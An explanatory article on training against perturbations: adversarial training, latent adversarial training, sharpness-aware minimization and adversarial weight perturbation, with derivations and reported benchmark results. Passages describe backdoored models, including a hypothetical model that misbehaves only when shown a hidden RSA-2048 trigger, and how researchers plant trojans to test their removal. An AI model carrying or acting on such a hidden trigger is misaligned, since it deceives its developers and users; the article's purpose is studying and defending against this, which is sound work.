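# Perturbing weights or activations in training: adversarial weight perturbation, sharpness-aware minimization and latent adversarial training

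## What does training against perturbations mean, and what can be perturbed?

Training against perturbations means training a neural network to give the right output even when it is disturbed. During training, the developer runs a search procedure, called the adversary, to find the small disturbance that does the most damage. The adversary can disturb the network's inputs, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output, or the network's parameters.

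A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input such as an image passes through a series of layers, and the numbers each layer computes for that input are called activations. Activations therefore change from one input to the next, even though the weights stay the same. A loss function compares the network's output with the correct answer and returns a single number, which is higher when the output is worse. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss rises as each weight (or each pixel, or each activation) increases. Ordinary training takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient of their average loss with respect to the weights, moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

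### The inner attack and the outer training step

Research on this subject began with images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a barely perceptible change to an image, found by maximizing the network's error, could make the network misclassify it. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to show why a tiny change to an input can matter so much. Suppose the model's score is the sum of each pixel value times a weight, and an adversary may move each pixel by at most $\epsilon$. The most damaging choice moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, which shifts the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' sizes. With 150,000 pixel values, weights of size 0.1 and $\epsilon = 0.01$,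 the score shifts by 150. Moving each pixel up or down by the same amount at random typically shifts the score by about 0.4, because the contributions mostly cancel. Random noise is therefore a poor substitute for an adversary, and the difference between the worst direction and an average one also arises when the weights are perturbed.

Adversarial training (AT) is training on inputs altered, within a small bound, to raise the model's loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem, a form with a long history in robust optimization. In outline:

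$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{\delta \in S} \; \mathcal{L}(\theta, \delta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\delta$ for the perturbation, $S$ for the set of perturbations the adversary may use, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss under that perturbation. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is the training. This form is appealing because it defines the goal separately from the method used to reach it. If the inner maximum is low, then no perturbation in $S$ does much harm, including ones nobody has thought of, but this guarantee does not extend to perturbations outside $S$.

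Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it. The usual tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs when it serves as an attack:

1. Start with $\delta$ at zero or at a random point inside the bound, and hold the weights fixed.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$.
3. Move $\delta$ a small step uphill. When the bound limits each coordinate separately, the step commonly uses only the sign of each slope, $\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L})$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.
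4. If $\delta$ has left the allowed set, project it back to the nearest allowed point. For a limit on each coordinate this means clipping; for a limit on ordinary (Euclidean) length it means shrinking the vector.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.

A single step of size $\epsilon$ from $\delta = 0$ gives the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which takes less compute than a multi-step attack but is weaker. After the attack, the training step holds $\delta$ fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbed point, and updates the weights to reduce the loss.

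Holding $\delta$ fixed while computing the gradient needs justification, since changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, by which this gradient is the true gradient of the worst-case loss if $\delta$ is the exact and only maximizer. PGD finds only an approximate maximizer, so the theorem is more a motivation here than a guarantee. For the same reason, a low loss under PGD does not prove that a network is safe from a better attack, though Mądry and colleagues conjecture that attacks relying only on gradients will not do significantly better.

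With $k$ attack steps, each weight update needs roughly $k + 1$ passes forward and backward through the network, compared with one in ordinary training.

### One objective, three places for the perturbation

The variants are easier to compare if we split the network in two, as *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) does. A feature extractor $f$ with weights $\theta_1$ turns each of the $n$ training inputs $x_i$ into activations at a chosen layer. The rest of the network, $g$ with weights $\theta_2$, turns those activations into an output, and the loss compares that output with the correct answer $y_i$.

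With the perturbation on the input, the objective is adversarial training:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i + \delta_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

With the perturbation on the activations, it is latent adversarial training (LAT), meaning training while an adversary alters the model's hidden activations within a bound:

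$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

With the perturbation on the weights, the adversary adds $v = (v_1, v_2)$ to both sets of weights:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{\|v\| \le \rho} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\big(g_{\theta_2 + v_2}(f_{\theta_1 + v_1}(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

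Adversarial training (AT) and latent adversarial training (LAT) differ only in where they apply the perturbation. AT perturbs the input, while LAT perturbs the activations at a chosen cut in the network. If the cut comes before the first layer, $f$, the part of the network before the cut, is the identity and LAT is the same as AT. If the cut comes at the very end, the adversary changes the output directly and training against it teaches the network little, so the useful cuts are somewhere in between.

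In the weight objective, the maximum is outside the sum. A per-example adversary, such as one that perturbs inputs or activations, picks a separate $\delta_i$ for each example. The weight adversary is shared, so it must pick a single $v$ to raise the average loss over all the examples. Suppose moving a single weight by $v$ changes one example's loss to $1 + v$ and another's to $1 - v$, with $v$ limited to 0.1 in either direction. The shared adversary can't raise the average loss, which is 1 for every $v$. A per-example adversary would use $+0.1$ for the first example and $-0.1$ for the second, raising the average to 1.1. In general, at the same radius, a shared adversary can never raise the average loss more than a per-example one.

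In practice, the number of training examples that share a weight perturbation varies. *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2022) distinguishes a perturbation that all $n$ training examples share from one that a group of $m$ examples shares; with $m = 1$, each example gets its own. Implementations normally compute the perturbation from the current batch or a smaller group. When several processors split a batch, each typically computes a perturbation from its own portion, partly because this reduces communication between them (*Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, 2025).

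Compute is a large part of why people share one weight perturbation across a batch. Each example already has its own activations in memory, so a single backward pass yields a separate activation gradient for every example. But the whole batch uses one set of weights, so perturbing them differently for each example requires a separate copy of the model for each. According to *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting* (2021), this requires $2N$ forward and $2N$ backward passes for a batch of $N$, compared with two of each for the shared version. Input perturbations can also be shared across examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology report from the US standards agency NIST, uses "functional attack" for an attack optimized for a set of data instead of a single data point.

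In weight perturbation, the minimization and the maximization both act on the model's parameters, as *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) notes. In adversarial training on images, the adversary changes the image while the trainer changes the weights. When both change the weights, the training procedure has to remove the adversary's perturbation after using it to compute the update.

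The radius, $\epsilon$ or $\rho$, also means different things for inputs, activations and weights, so an $\epsilon$ of 1 on activations is not comparable to a $\rho$ of 1 on weights. A limit per pixel is easy to interpret because all pixels share a scale. Activations have no shared scale, and a network can make them larger. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that networks with unbounded hidden units made their activations very large, which makes a fixed perturbation relatively small. Weights can also be rescaled. With the common ReLU units, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the function unchanged but changes how large a step of fixed length is relative to each layer's weights. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) therefore limits each layer's perturbation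 to a fraction $\gamma$ of the size of that layer's weights.

### Why attack what no user can touch?

Someone who sends a picture or a prompt to a model controls only the input, so the reason for adversarial training (AT) on inputs is clear. The reason for perturbing weights or activations is less obvious. Casper and colleagues state that their threat model excludes attackers with access to the activations, and that resistance to activation attacks is not their final aim.

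Latent adversarial training relaxes the search for attacks by replacing those that real inputs can produce with a larger set that is easier to search. Some points in activation space do not correspond to any real input. An adversary that can also use these points has more ways to cause a failure, and it does not need to find an input that leads to them. In language models, perturbing activations has the further advantage that they are continuous, whereas text consists of discrete tokens, which a gradient cannot change in small steps.

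In a standard example, a model behaves well except when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number that nobody is known to have factored. The model can easily detect this trigger, because checking a proposed factorization takes one multiplication. The developer cannot write the trigger down, and adversarial training on inputs will never find it. But the model must have some internal state that represents the presence of the factors. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests generating that state directly and training against it.

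Enlarging the set of perturbations makes failures easier for the adversary to find but harder for the model to avoid. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* sets out two conditions that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed for a good relaxation. It must be easy for the adversary to produce a failure case if one exists, and still easy enough for the model never to fail. Past some point, a larger set includes cases that no reasonable model could handle. The DeepMind document gives the example of an internal state corresponding to the belief that the developer actually wants the bad action. Training a model to resist that state would teach it the wrong lesson. In practice, LAT uses cruder limits, mainly the radius $\epsilon$. Casper and colleagues also clip perturbed activations to the range of values in the current batch, to keep the attack out of irrelevant regions.

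A relaxation in the strict sense contains every real attack, so a model that is safe against the larger set is also safe against the real attacks. A ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the activations of an ordinary input may not contain every real attack, because a trigger might move the activations much further than $\epsilon$. The ball would then include many states that no input can produce but exclude the one that the trigger produces. LAT relies instead on the possibility that modest perturbations in deeper layers, which represent concepts more abstractly, activate the same mechanisms as a strange input would. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, present this as a hypothesis, which has to be tested by experiment.

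Sheshadri and colleagues also distinguish two aims for the inner attack. An untargeted attack raises the loss on the correct answer, as in the formulas above, while a targeted attack lowers the loss on a specific bad answer $\tilde{y}_i$, such as compliance with a harmful request. A targeted attack requires the developer to know roughly what bad behaviour to look for. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) combines the two. The adversary takes 16 PGD steps on the activations at the word-embedding layer and at layers 8, 16 and 24, pushing the model away from a harmless reply and towards a harmful one. The trainer then takes four steps towards the harmless reply and away from the harmful one.

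Weights were perturbed from the start for a different reason, which was to improve performance on new data. Training can directly lower only the loss on the training examples, but the developer cares about the loss on the whole population those examples came from. A large network has many settings of its weights that fit the training data about equally well but do unequally well on new data. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) proposed choosing among them by looking for weights whose entire neighbourhood has low training loss. Its method, SAM, approximates the weight objective above. The intuition is that new data shift the loss surface a little, and the shift does less harm to a solution in a wide minimum than to one in a narrow minimum. SAM involves no attacker, but adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) does, since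 it perturbs the inputs and the weights together to help adversarial training carry over to new data.

These methods can be useful for purposes other than the ones they were designed for. In *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, Sankaranarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2017) perturbed activations mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary test images, and treated robustness as a by-product. Latent adversarial training in language models has nearly the opposite priorities.

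### Three goals that need separate tests

Accuracy on new data is the oldest of the goals. Developers measure it on a test set that they didn't use in training. The generalization gap is the difference between performance on training data and on test data. A network with 99% accuracy in training and 94% on the test set has a gap of 5 points. The robust generalization gap is the difference between accuracy on attacked training examples and accuracy on attacked test examples. A method that narrows either gap is an improvement only if test performance also rises, because a network that scores 50% on both sets has no gap but is useless for most purposes.

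Robustness to attacks means keeping the right output when somebody manipulates the input. A claim of robustness is incomplete unless it specifies which attacks. Good results against the kind of perturbation used in training show that the training worked, but not how the network will perform against a different kind, such as a larger change confined to one patch of the image, or a persuasive prompt instead of a string of nonsense characters. Tests on attack types held out of training can measure this.

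The remaining goal is to remove behaviours whose trigger is unknown. A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be almost anything, such as a sticker in a photograph or a particular phrase, but Vassilev and colleagues note that it must be rare in normal use for the trojan to go unnoticed. This rarity makes the trojan hard to train away, because the model already gives correct answers on ordinary data, so the loss is low and its gradient contains little information about the hidden behaviour. AT with a small radius searches only small changes to normal inputs, so it can miss triggers that differ more from those inputs. Researchers study the problem by planting a trojan themselves, training the model further without showing the trigger, and then presenting the trigger to see whether the behaviour survives.

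A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, a model with a working trojan can have perfect test accuracy, since whoever planted the trojan wanted the model to look normal.

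## How does sharpness-aware minimization work?

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) trains a network to minimize the highest loss near its current weights, rather than the loss at those weights. Finding the highest loss exactly is infeasible in a network with millions of weights, so SAM uses one gradient computation to estimate where it lies. It then computes a second gradient at that point and uses it to update the network.

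### Deriving the update

Let $w$ stand for all the network's weights and $L(w)$ for the average training loss. Foret and colleagues start from a theorem about the loss on the whole population, $L_{\mathcal{D}}(w)$. With high probability over the choice of training set,

$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(w) \;\le\; \max_{\|v\|_2 \le \rho} L(w+v) \;+\; h\big(\|w\|_2^2/\rho^2\big)$$

where $v$ is a perturbation of the weights and $h$ is an increasing function. The theorem assumes that adding random noise to the weights does not lower the population loss. Its right-hand side suggests lowering the worst loss within radius $\rho$ while keeping the weights small. The exact form of $h$ owes much to the details of the proof, so Foret and colleagues replace it with the usual penalty on large weights and minimize

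$$\max_{\|v\|_2 \le \rho} L(w+v) \;+\; \lambda \|w\|_2^2$$

The first term equals the ordinary loss $L(w)$ plus the sharpness, meaning here the rise in loss in the worst direction within the radius.

The theorem motivates the method but does not predict how well it will perform. For a loss between 0 and 1, a bound above 1 is uninformative. By the formula in the proof, the bound exceeds 1 whenever $\|w\|_2^2$ is greater than $\rho^2(e^{4n/k}-1)$, with $n$ training examples and $k$ weights. For 50,000 images and 36 million weights, this includes any weight vector longer than about 7% of $\rho$, and the weight vectors of real networks are far longer than that.

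The algorithm follows from the objective in four steps.

1. For a small perturbation, $L(w+v) \approx L(w) + v^\top g$, where $g = \nabla L(w)$ is the gradient at the current weights.
2. Among all vectors of length at most $\rho$, the one that makes $v^\top g$ largest points along $g$. The estimated worst perturbation is therefore the gradient rescaled to length $\rho$: $\hat{v} = \rho\, g / \|g\|_2$.
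3. The trainer now needs the gradient of $L(w+\hat{v}(w))$. By the chain rule this is $\nabla L(w+\hat{v})$ plus a second term, which arises because $\hat{v}$ itself depends on $w$. The second term involves the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. SAM drops it.
4. The trainer restores the original weights and subtracts the remaining gradient from them: $w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla L(w+\hat{v})$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

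In practice $L$ is the loss on one batch, and both gradients have to come from the same batch. Xie, Pethick and Cevher (2024) found in *SAMPa* that SAM can do worse than ordinary training if they come from different batches. Step 4 above uses plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but any other optimizer can use the second gradient instead, as the pseudocode in *Bi-LoRA* (2025) shows. For language models, the usual choice is AdamW.

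Dropping the Hessian term makes little difference when the gradient is large. Since $\hat{v}$ always has length $\rho$, a small change in the weights can only rotate it, and a slight rotation away from the steepest direction barely changes the loss. The same change in the weights rotates $\hat{v}$ more as the gradient shrinks, because the term contains the factor $\rho/\|g\|$. Foret and colleagues trained a small network with and without the term. The two updates pointed in almost the same direction for the first half of training and diverged near the end. Training without the term gave the lower test error, and they had no explanation for this.

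### A worked example

In this example, SAM minimizes the loss $L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}(10w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, which curves ten times more along $w_1$ than along $w_2$. It starts at $w = (1, 1)$ with $\rho = 0.1$.

- The gradient is $(10, 1)$, with length $\sqrt{101} \approx 10.05$.
- The perturbation is $0.1 \times (10, 1)/10.05 \approx (0.0995, 0.00995)$.
- At the shifted weights, $(1.0995, 1.00995)$, the gradient is about $(10.995, 1.010)$.

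The steep component has grown by about 10% and the shallow one by about 1%. With a learning rate of 0.05, ordinary gradient descent moves the weights to $(0.5, 0.95)$, while SAM moves them to about $(0.450, 0.9495)$. SAM's extra movement is almost entirely along the steep direction. The one-step estimate of the worst point is also very accurate here, with a loss of 6.5545 compared with a true maximum of 6.5546 within the radius.

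### SAM as a penalty on the gradient's length

Putting $\hat{v}$ back into the first-order approximation gives $\hat{v}^\top g = \rho\,\|g\|$, so that

$$\max_{\|v\|_2 \le \rho} L(w+v) \;\approx\; L(w) + \rho\,\|\nabla L(w)\|_2$$

To first order, SAM adds $\rho$ times the gradient norm to the loss. It is therefore related to gradient regularization, which penalizes the gradient norm directly. In the example, this approximation gives $5.5 + 0.1 \times 10.05 = 6.505$, slightly below the true 6.555 because it ignores curvature.

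The gradient of this penalty is $\rho H g/\|g\|$, where $H$ is the Hessian. In the example it is $(0.995, 0.00995)$, exactly the difference between the shifted and original gradients. For a loss that is not quadratic, the match is approximate. SAM therefore gets the effect of second derivatives by computing two ordinary gradients. Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, use the penalty form for analysis but prefer SAM's perturbation for training, because the explicit penalty introduces badly behaved second derivatives.

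At an exact minimum the gradient is zero, so the penalty is zero however sharp the minimum is. SAM's tendency to move towards flatter minima depends on the rescaling in step 2, which keeps the perturbation at length $\rho$ even when the gradient is very small. *Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima* (Si and Yun, 2023) illustrates this with the loss $(xy-1)^2$. Every point on the curve $xy = 1$ is a minimum with zero loss. Gradient descent stops near the first one it reaches, while SAM keeps moving along the curve towards $(1,1)$, where the minimum is flattest. Without the rescaling, SAM behaves much like gradient descent because its perturbation shrinks along with the gradient.

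The same constant push also stops SAM from settling at the minimum. Si and Yun prove that with random batches and a fixed $\rho$, SAM is guaranteed only to reach a neighbourhood of the minimum, even on well-behaved bowl-shaped losses. The remaining error can be proportional to $\rho^2$, and they construct cases in which it never goes away.

### How much accuracy does it add?

Each SAM update takes two gradient computations, so Foret and colleagues also trained the baseline for twice as many epochs (passes through the training data) and reported the better of its results at the normal and doubled lengths. They ran each CIFAR experiment five times from different starting weights. CIFAR consists of two sets of 50,000 small training photographs, one with 10 classes and the other with 100. They chose $\rho$ from six values between 0.01 and 0.5 by testing on a tenth of the training data, though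 a fixed 0.05 did nearly as well in most cases.

When WideResNet-28-10, a standard image network, was trained for 200 epochs with basic augmentation (random crops and flips), SAM reduced its test error from 3.5% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.8% to 16.5% on CIFAR-100. The gain was smaller where other safeguards against overfitting were already strong. For example, SAM reduced the CIFAR-100 error of a PyramidNet with two further regularization techniques only from 10.6% to 10.3%.

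On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection with 1,000 classes, SAM's benefit grew with the length of training. SAM reduced ResNet-50's error from 22.9% to 22.5% with 100 epochs of training and from 22.3% to 20.9% with 400. For the deeper ResNet-101, extending training from 200 to 400 epochs raised the error from 20.9% to 22.3% without SAM, a clear case of overfitting, but lowered it from 19.4% to 19.0% with SAM. ResNet-152's best error was 20.3% without SAM and 18.4% with it.

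Later comparisons found smaller gains. Xie and colleagues trained five architectures with SGD for 400 epochs and with SAM for 200. Average accuracy was 95.5% with SGD and 95.8% with SAM on CIFAR-10, and 77.9% with SGD and 78.9% with SAM on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, SAM improved WideResNet-28-10 by 1.8 points but a VGG network by only 0.1.

The largest reported effect is on mislabelled data. Both groups replaced a share of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones, trained a ResNet-32, and measured accuracy on correctly labelled test images:

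| Share of corrupted labels | SGD, 2020 | SAM, 2020 | SGD, 2024 | SAM, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.8% | 95.1% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| 40% | 68.8% | 93.4% | 84.2% | 89.8% |
| 60% | 48.2% | 90.5% | 76.3% | 83.8% |
| 80% | 26.2% | 77.9% | 44.4% | 48.0% |

The 2020 columns come from Foret and colleagues and the 2024 columns from Xie and colleagues. SAM beats SGD in every row, but at 80% noise its lead is 52 points in the 2020 results and under 4 in the 2024 results. One likely reason is that Xie and colleagues kept the version of each network that scored best on validation data during training, which avoids the late phase in which SGD memorizes wrong labels. If so, SAM's advantage in the 2020 experiment came partly from protecting against the effects of training too long, which early stopping also does.

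### Smaller groups and m-sharpness

The derivation uses one perturbation for the whole training set, but in the CIFAR experiments each of the eight processors computed its own perturbation from 32 examples. The corresponding measure, which Foret and colleagues call m-sharpness, is the average increase in loss when each group of $m$ examples gets its own worst perturbation.

To test whether the group size $m$ matters, they trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a range of values. Smaller groups tended to give lower test error. They also measured the m-sharpness of many trained networks from a public competition on predicting generalization, and found that it carried more information about the generalization gap when $m$ was smaller. Sharpness over the full training set, which their theorem uses, was therefore a weaker predictor of the gap.

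The gradient-norm formula suggests why group size affects training. Each group adds a penalty of $\rho$ times the norm of its own gradient. Late in training, the full gradient can be close to zero because the gradients of different examples cancel, while the gradients of small groups are still large. Using small groups therefore keeps the penalty from vanishing, and the penalty also discourages disagreement between the gradients of different examples. *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise* formalizes this kind of explanation by deriving an implicit sharpness penalty from the noise in small-group gradients.

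*VASSO* (2025) disputes that smaller groups are always better, because the effect depends on the curvature of the particular loss. It also argues that noise alone cannot explain the benefit, since a perturbation computed from a different batch of the same size is just as noisy but works less well. Group size also affects the kind of flatness. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites theory that SAM on single examples lowers curvature in the average direction, while SAM on the full training set lowers it in the worst direction. The single-example case is also the closest to perturbing activations.

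Groups smaller than one processor's share of the batch take longer, because the processor has to compute their perturbations one after another.

### Would a better search for the worst point help?

Searching more thoroughly for the worst nearby loss has so far improved SAM little or not at all, although it should help if SAM works by lowering that loss. Foret and colleagues replaced the single uphill step with up to five. On CIFAR-10 the test error stayed between 2.73% and 2.77%, while on CIFAR-100 it fell from 16.72% to 16.60%. Tiwary and Aananth (2024), in *1st-Order Magic*, found 97.3% accuracy with one step and 97.4% with five. They write in their abstract that the more precise versions generalize worse, but their accuracy figures show no such decline.

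The direction of the perturbation matters. Tiwary and Aananth moved the weights a distance $\rho$ in a random direction and reached 82.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100. This is about halfway between the figures for SGD (81.2%) and SAM (83.5%), which they took from Foret and colleagues. Training at shifted weights may therefore bring part of the gain whatever the direction, although the comparison mixes two sets of experiments. Other results for random directions are less favourable, and *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay* (2026) describes the evidence as dependent on the setting and the noise scale.

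Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, offer an explanation for both the success of one step and the disappointing results of several. The update is odd because the trainer computes the gradient at the shifted weights but applies it at the original ones. They argue that, from the original weights, this shifted gradient points closer to the worst nearby point than the original gradient does. The worked example is consistent with this. From $(1,1)$, the true worst point lies 0.092 units along $w_2$ for every unit along $w_1$. The original gradient has a ratio of 0.100 and the shifted gradient 0.092, so subtracting the shifted gradient moves the weights almost directly away from the worst point.

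When SAM takes several uphill steps, the path curves, so the last gradient points towards high loss from the end of the path but not necessarily from its start, where the trainer applies it. In one test on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, SAM's accuracy fell from 80.9% with one step to 80.7% with four.

XSAM searches explicitly for the worst direction. It tries 20 to 40 directions in the plane that contains the direction of the perturbation and the final gradient, and measures the loss at a fixed distance along each. It then moves the weights away from the direction with the highest loss. Because the best angle changes slowly, XSAM repeats the search only once per epoch, which lengthens a 2.40-hour training run to 2.43 hours. Accuracy rose from 80.9% to 81.2% on CIFAR-100 with one uphill step, and from 77.0% to 77.2% on ImageNet. These gains are consistent across the networks tested, but on most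 of the same tasks they are much smaller than SAM's gains over SGD. Solving SAM's objective more faithfully helps a little, so the objective probably explains some of SAM's benefit. Whether flatness itself causes the better accuracy is a separate dispute.

### Cost, and ways to reduce it

SAM's two gradient computations cannot run at the same time because the second depends on the first. This roughly doubles the time per update. Xie and colleagues remove the dependence by basing the perturbation on a gradient from a nearby point, so two processors can compute the gradients in parallel. Their method nearly halves the time per update but still computes both gradients.

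Other variants save computation by running the full SAM update on only some steps. LookSAM runs it every few steps and reuses part of it in between. AE-SAM runs it only when a large gradient suggests that the loss is locally sharp. In Xie and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-56, AE-SAM reached 94.5% accuracy, slightly above SAM's 94.3%, but LookSAM got 91.4%, below ordinary SGD.

The simplest way to save training time with SAM is to use it only late in training. In *Temperon*, Mastromichalakis (2026) ran SGD for 43 epochs and then SAM for the remaining 57, and obtained 82.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100, the same as with SAM throughout. Switching partway reached 82% in about a third less time.

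Other variants change the shape of the neighbourhood. ASAM lets larger weights move further, so rescaling the layers no longer affects the measured sharpness. Fisher SAM measures distance by how much the model's predictions change. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) instead adjusts the radius during training based on an estimate of the local sharpness.

### Language models

In early tests, SAM improved the fine-tuning of language models, especially when there was little data. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization* (2021), SAM raised a base-sized model's score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, by 7.2% in relative terms when only 5% of the training data was available.

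More recent fine-tuning results are mixed. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, on the nine tasks of GLUE, a similar test set, and SAM raised the average score from 74.6 to 76.6. About 1.6 of those 2 points came from one task with two possible answers, on which BERT scored below chance both with and without SAM. Scores on most of the other tasks rose slightly, and two fell. Mastromichalakis fine-tuned RoBERTa, a related model, on four GLUE tasks, and SAM with $\rho = 0.05$ lowered the score on all four. Smaller radii avoided the drop but didn't improve the scores.

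In pretraining, where a model learns to predict text from a very large collection, plain SAM has either made little difference or made results worse. Singh and colleagues trained models with up to 1.2 billion weights. At the three sizes from 24 to 118 million weights, SAM ended with a slightly higher loss than AdamW (3.59 against 3.57, for instance), despite using twice the compute per step. The largest SAM run broke down numerically until they introduced the perturbation gradually, and then it only matched AdamW.

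They trace the problem to two ways of shortening the gradient. The network can become a simpler function of its weights, as intended, or it can become overconfident. When the model puts nearly all its probability on one word, even the wrong one, the loss curves less with respect to the output scores. The two effects were of similar size for most of training in image models, but the second dominated in language models. Their alternative, Functional-SAM, uses the shifted weights only to compute how the outputs respond to the weights, and takes the error in the outputs from the original weights. Combined with a perturbation scaled to match AdamW's own steps, it lowered the largest model's loss from 3.08 to 3.05. Unlike the 2020 image experiments, this comparison gave both methods the same number of steps, so the baseline could not use the extra compute.

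Mastromichalakis found that plain SAM helped only slightly in pretraining a 124-million-weight GPT-2. It lowered the loss from 3.318 to 3.310, and training took 73% longer. When the model trained for 20 passes over the same small text collection, SAM raised the loss from 5.01 to 5.20. This is surprising, since one would expect protection against overfitting to help most when data is repeated.

SAM may be more useful for helping a language model keep its abilities when it is modified after pretraining. Watts and colleagues continued training OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on 50 billion more tokens (pieces of text), once with the standard recipe and once with SAM. The SAM version was slightly worse at first, averaging 42.9 against 43.2 on a set of benchmarks. But it lost 31% less of its earlier ability than the standard version after fine-tuning on mathematics problems,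 and 40% less after compression to 4 bits per weight. There was no such benefit after fine-tuning on a music dataset. Fine-tuning and compression both change the weights, so low sensitivity to weight changes helps directly, whether or not it improves performance on new data. In a smaller model, using SAM for only the last tenth of pretraining kept much of the benefit and increased compute by about 10%.

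## Does adversarial weight perturbation stop robust overfitting?

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) removes nearly all robust overfitting on some image datasets and only part of it on others. In robust overfitting, test robustness falls during adversarial training (AT) while training robustness keeps rising. AWP also raises the best robustness a network reaches during training, though by much less. Since 2023, training on millions of generated images without AWP has brought larger gains than AWP did.

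### How test robustness falls during training

In ordinary training, developers often train a large network for as long as they can, because test accuracy tends to keep improving even after the network fits its training data perfectly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that in adversarial training, continuing this long lowers accuracy on attacked test images. In their main experiment on CIFAR-10, the adversary could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, after 100 epochs and again after 150. Accuracy on attacked test images rose to 56.8% shortly after the first reduction, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept dropping.

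Robust overfitting occurred on every dataset tested. Robust test accuracy fell from 61.0% to 54.4% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, with each pixel value allowed to change by at most 4, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. When the limit applied to the perturbation's Euclidean length instead, the fall was smaller on the three small datasets (2.7 points on CIFAR-10, for example) but even larger on ImageNet. Lowering the learning rate gradually smoothed the accuracy curve, but robustness still declined, and its peak was lower.

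These results changed how researchers judged earlier progress. TRADES, a popular variant of AT, minimizes the loss on the clean image plus a penalty for any difference between the predictions on the clean and attacked images. Its reported advantage over plain AT came from comparing an early TRADES checkpoint with a fully trained AT network. When Rice and colleagues stopped plain AT early too, it did slightly better than the reported TRADES result (57.7% against 56.6%). TRADES also overfitted when they trained it to the end.

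They then tested the usual remedies for overfitting on a PreAct ResNet-18, a fairly small image network. Early stopping, guided by 1,000 images held out of training, gave 53.1% robust test accuracy. No other remedy did better when training ran to the end:

| Remedy | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the weights' absolute size | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| Penalty on the weights' squared size | 53.6% | 44.8% |
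| Blanking out a patch of each image | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Blending pairs of images and labels | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 500,000 extra images with machine-made labels | 59.8% | 52.9% |

Only the extra images, combined with early stopping, clearly beat early stopping alone. Wider networks were more robust but overfitted as well.

Early stopping ends training before the network has learned everything it could. In a similar run by Wu, Xia and Wang, who introduced AWP in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, training robustness was only about 60% at the stopping point. By epoch 200 it had risen to 84%, but test robustness had fallen to 43%. AWP aims to let training continue without this loss of test robustness.

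### The AWP update

AWP adds a shared weight adversary to the per-example input adversary of AT:

$$\min_{w} \; \max_{\|v_l\| \le \gamma \|w_l\|} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_{w+v}(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $w_l$ and $v_l$ are the weights and the perturbation of layer $l$. In the default version, each training step works as follows.

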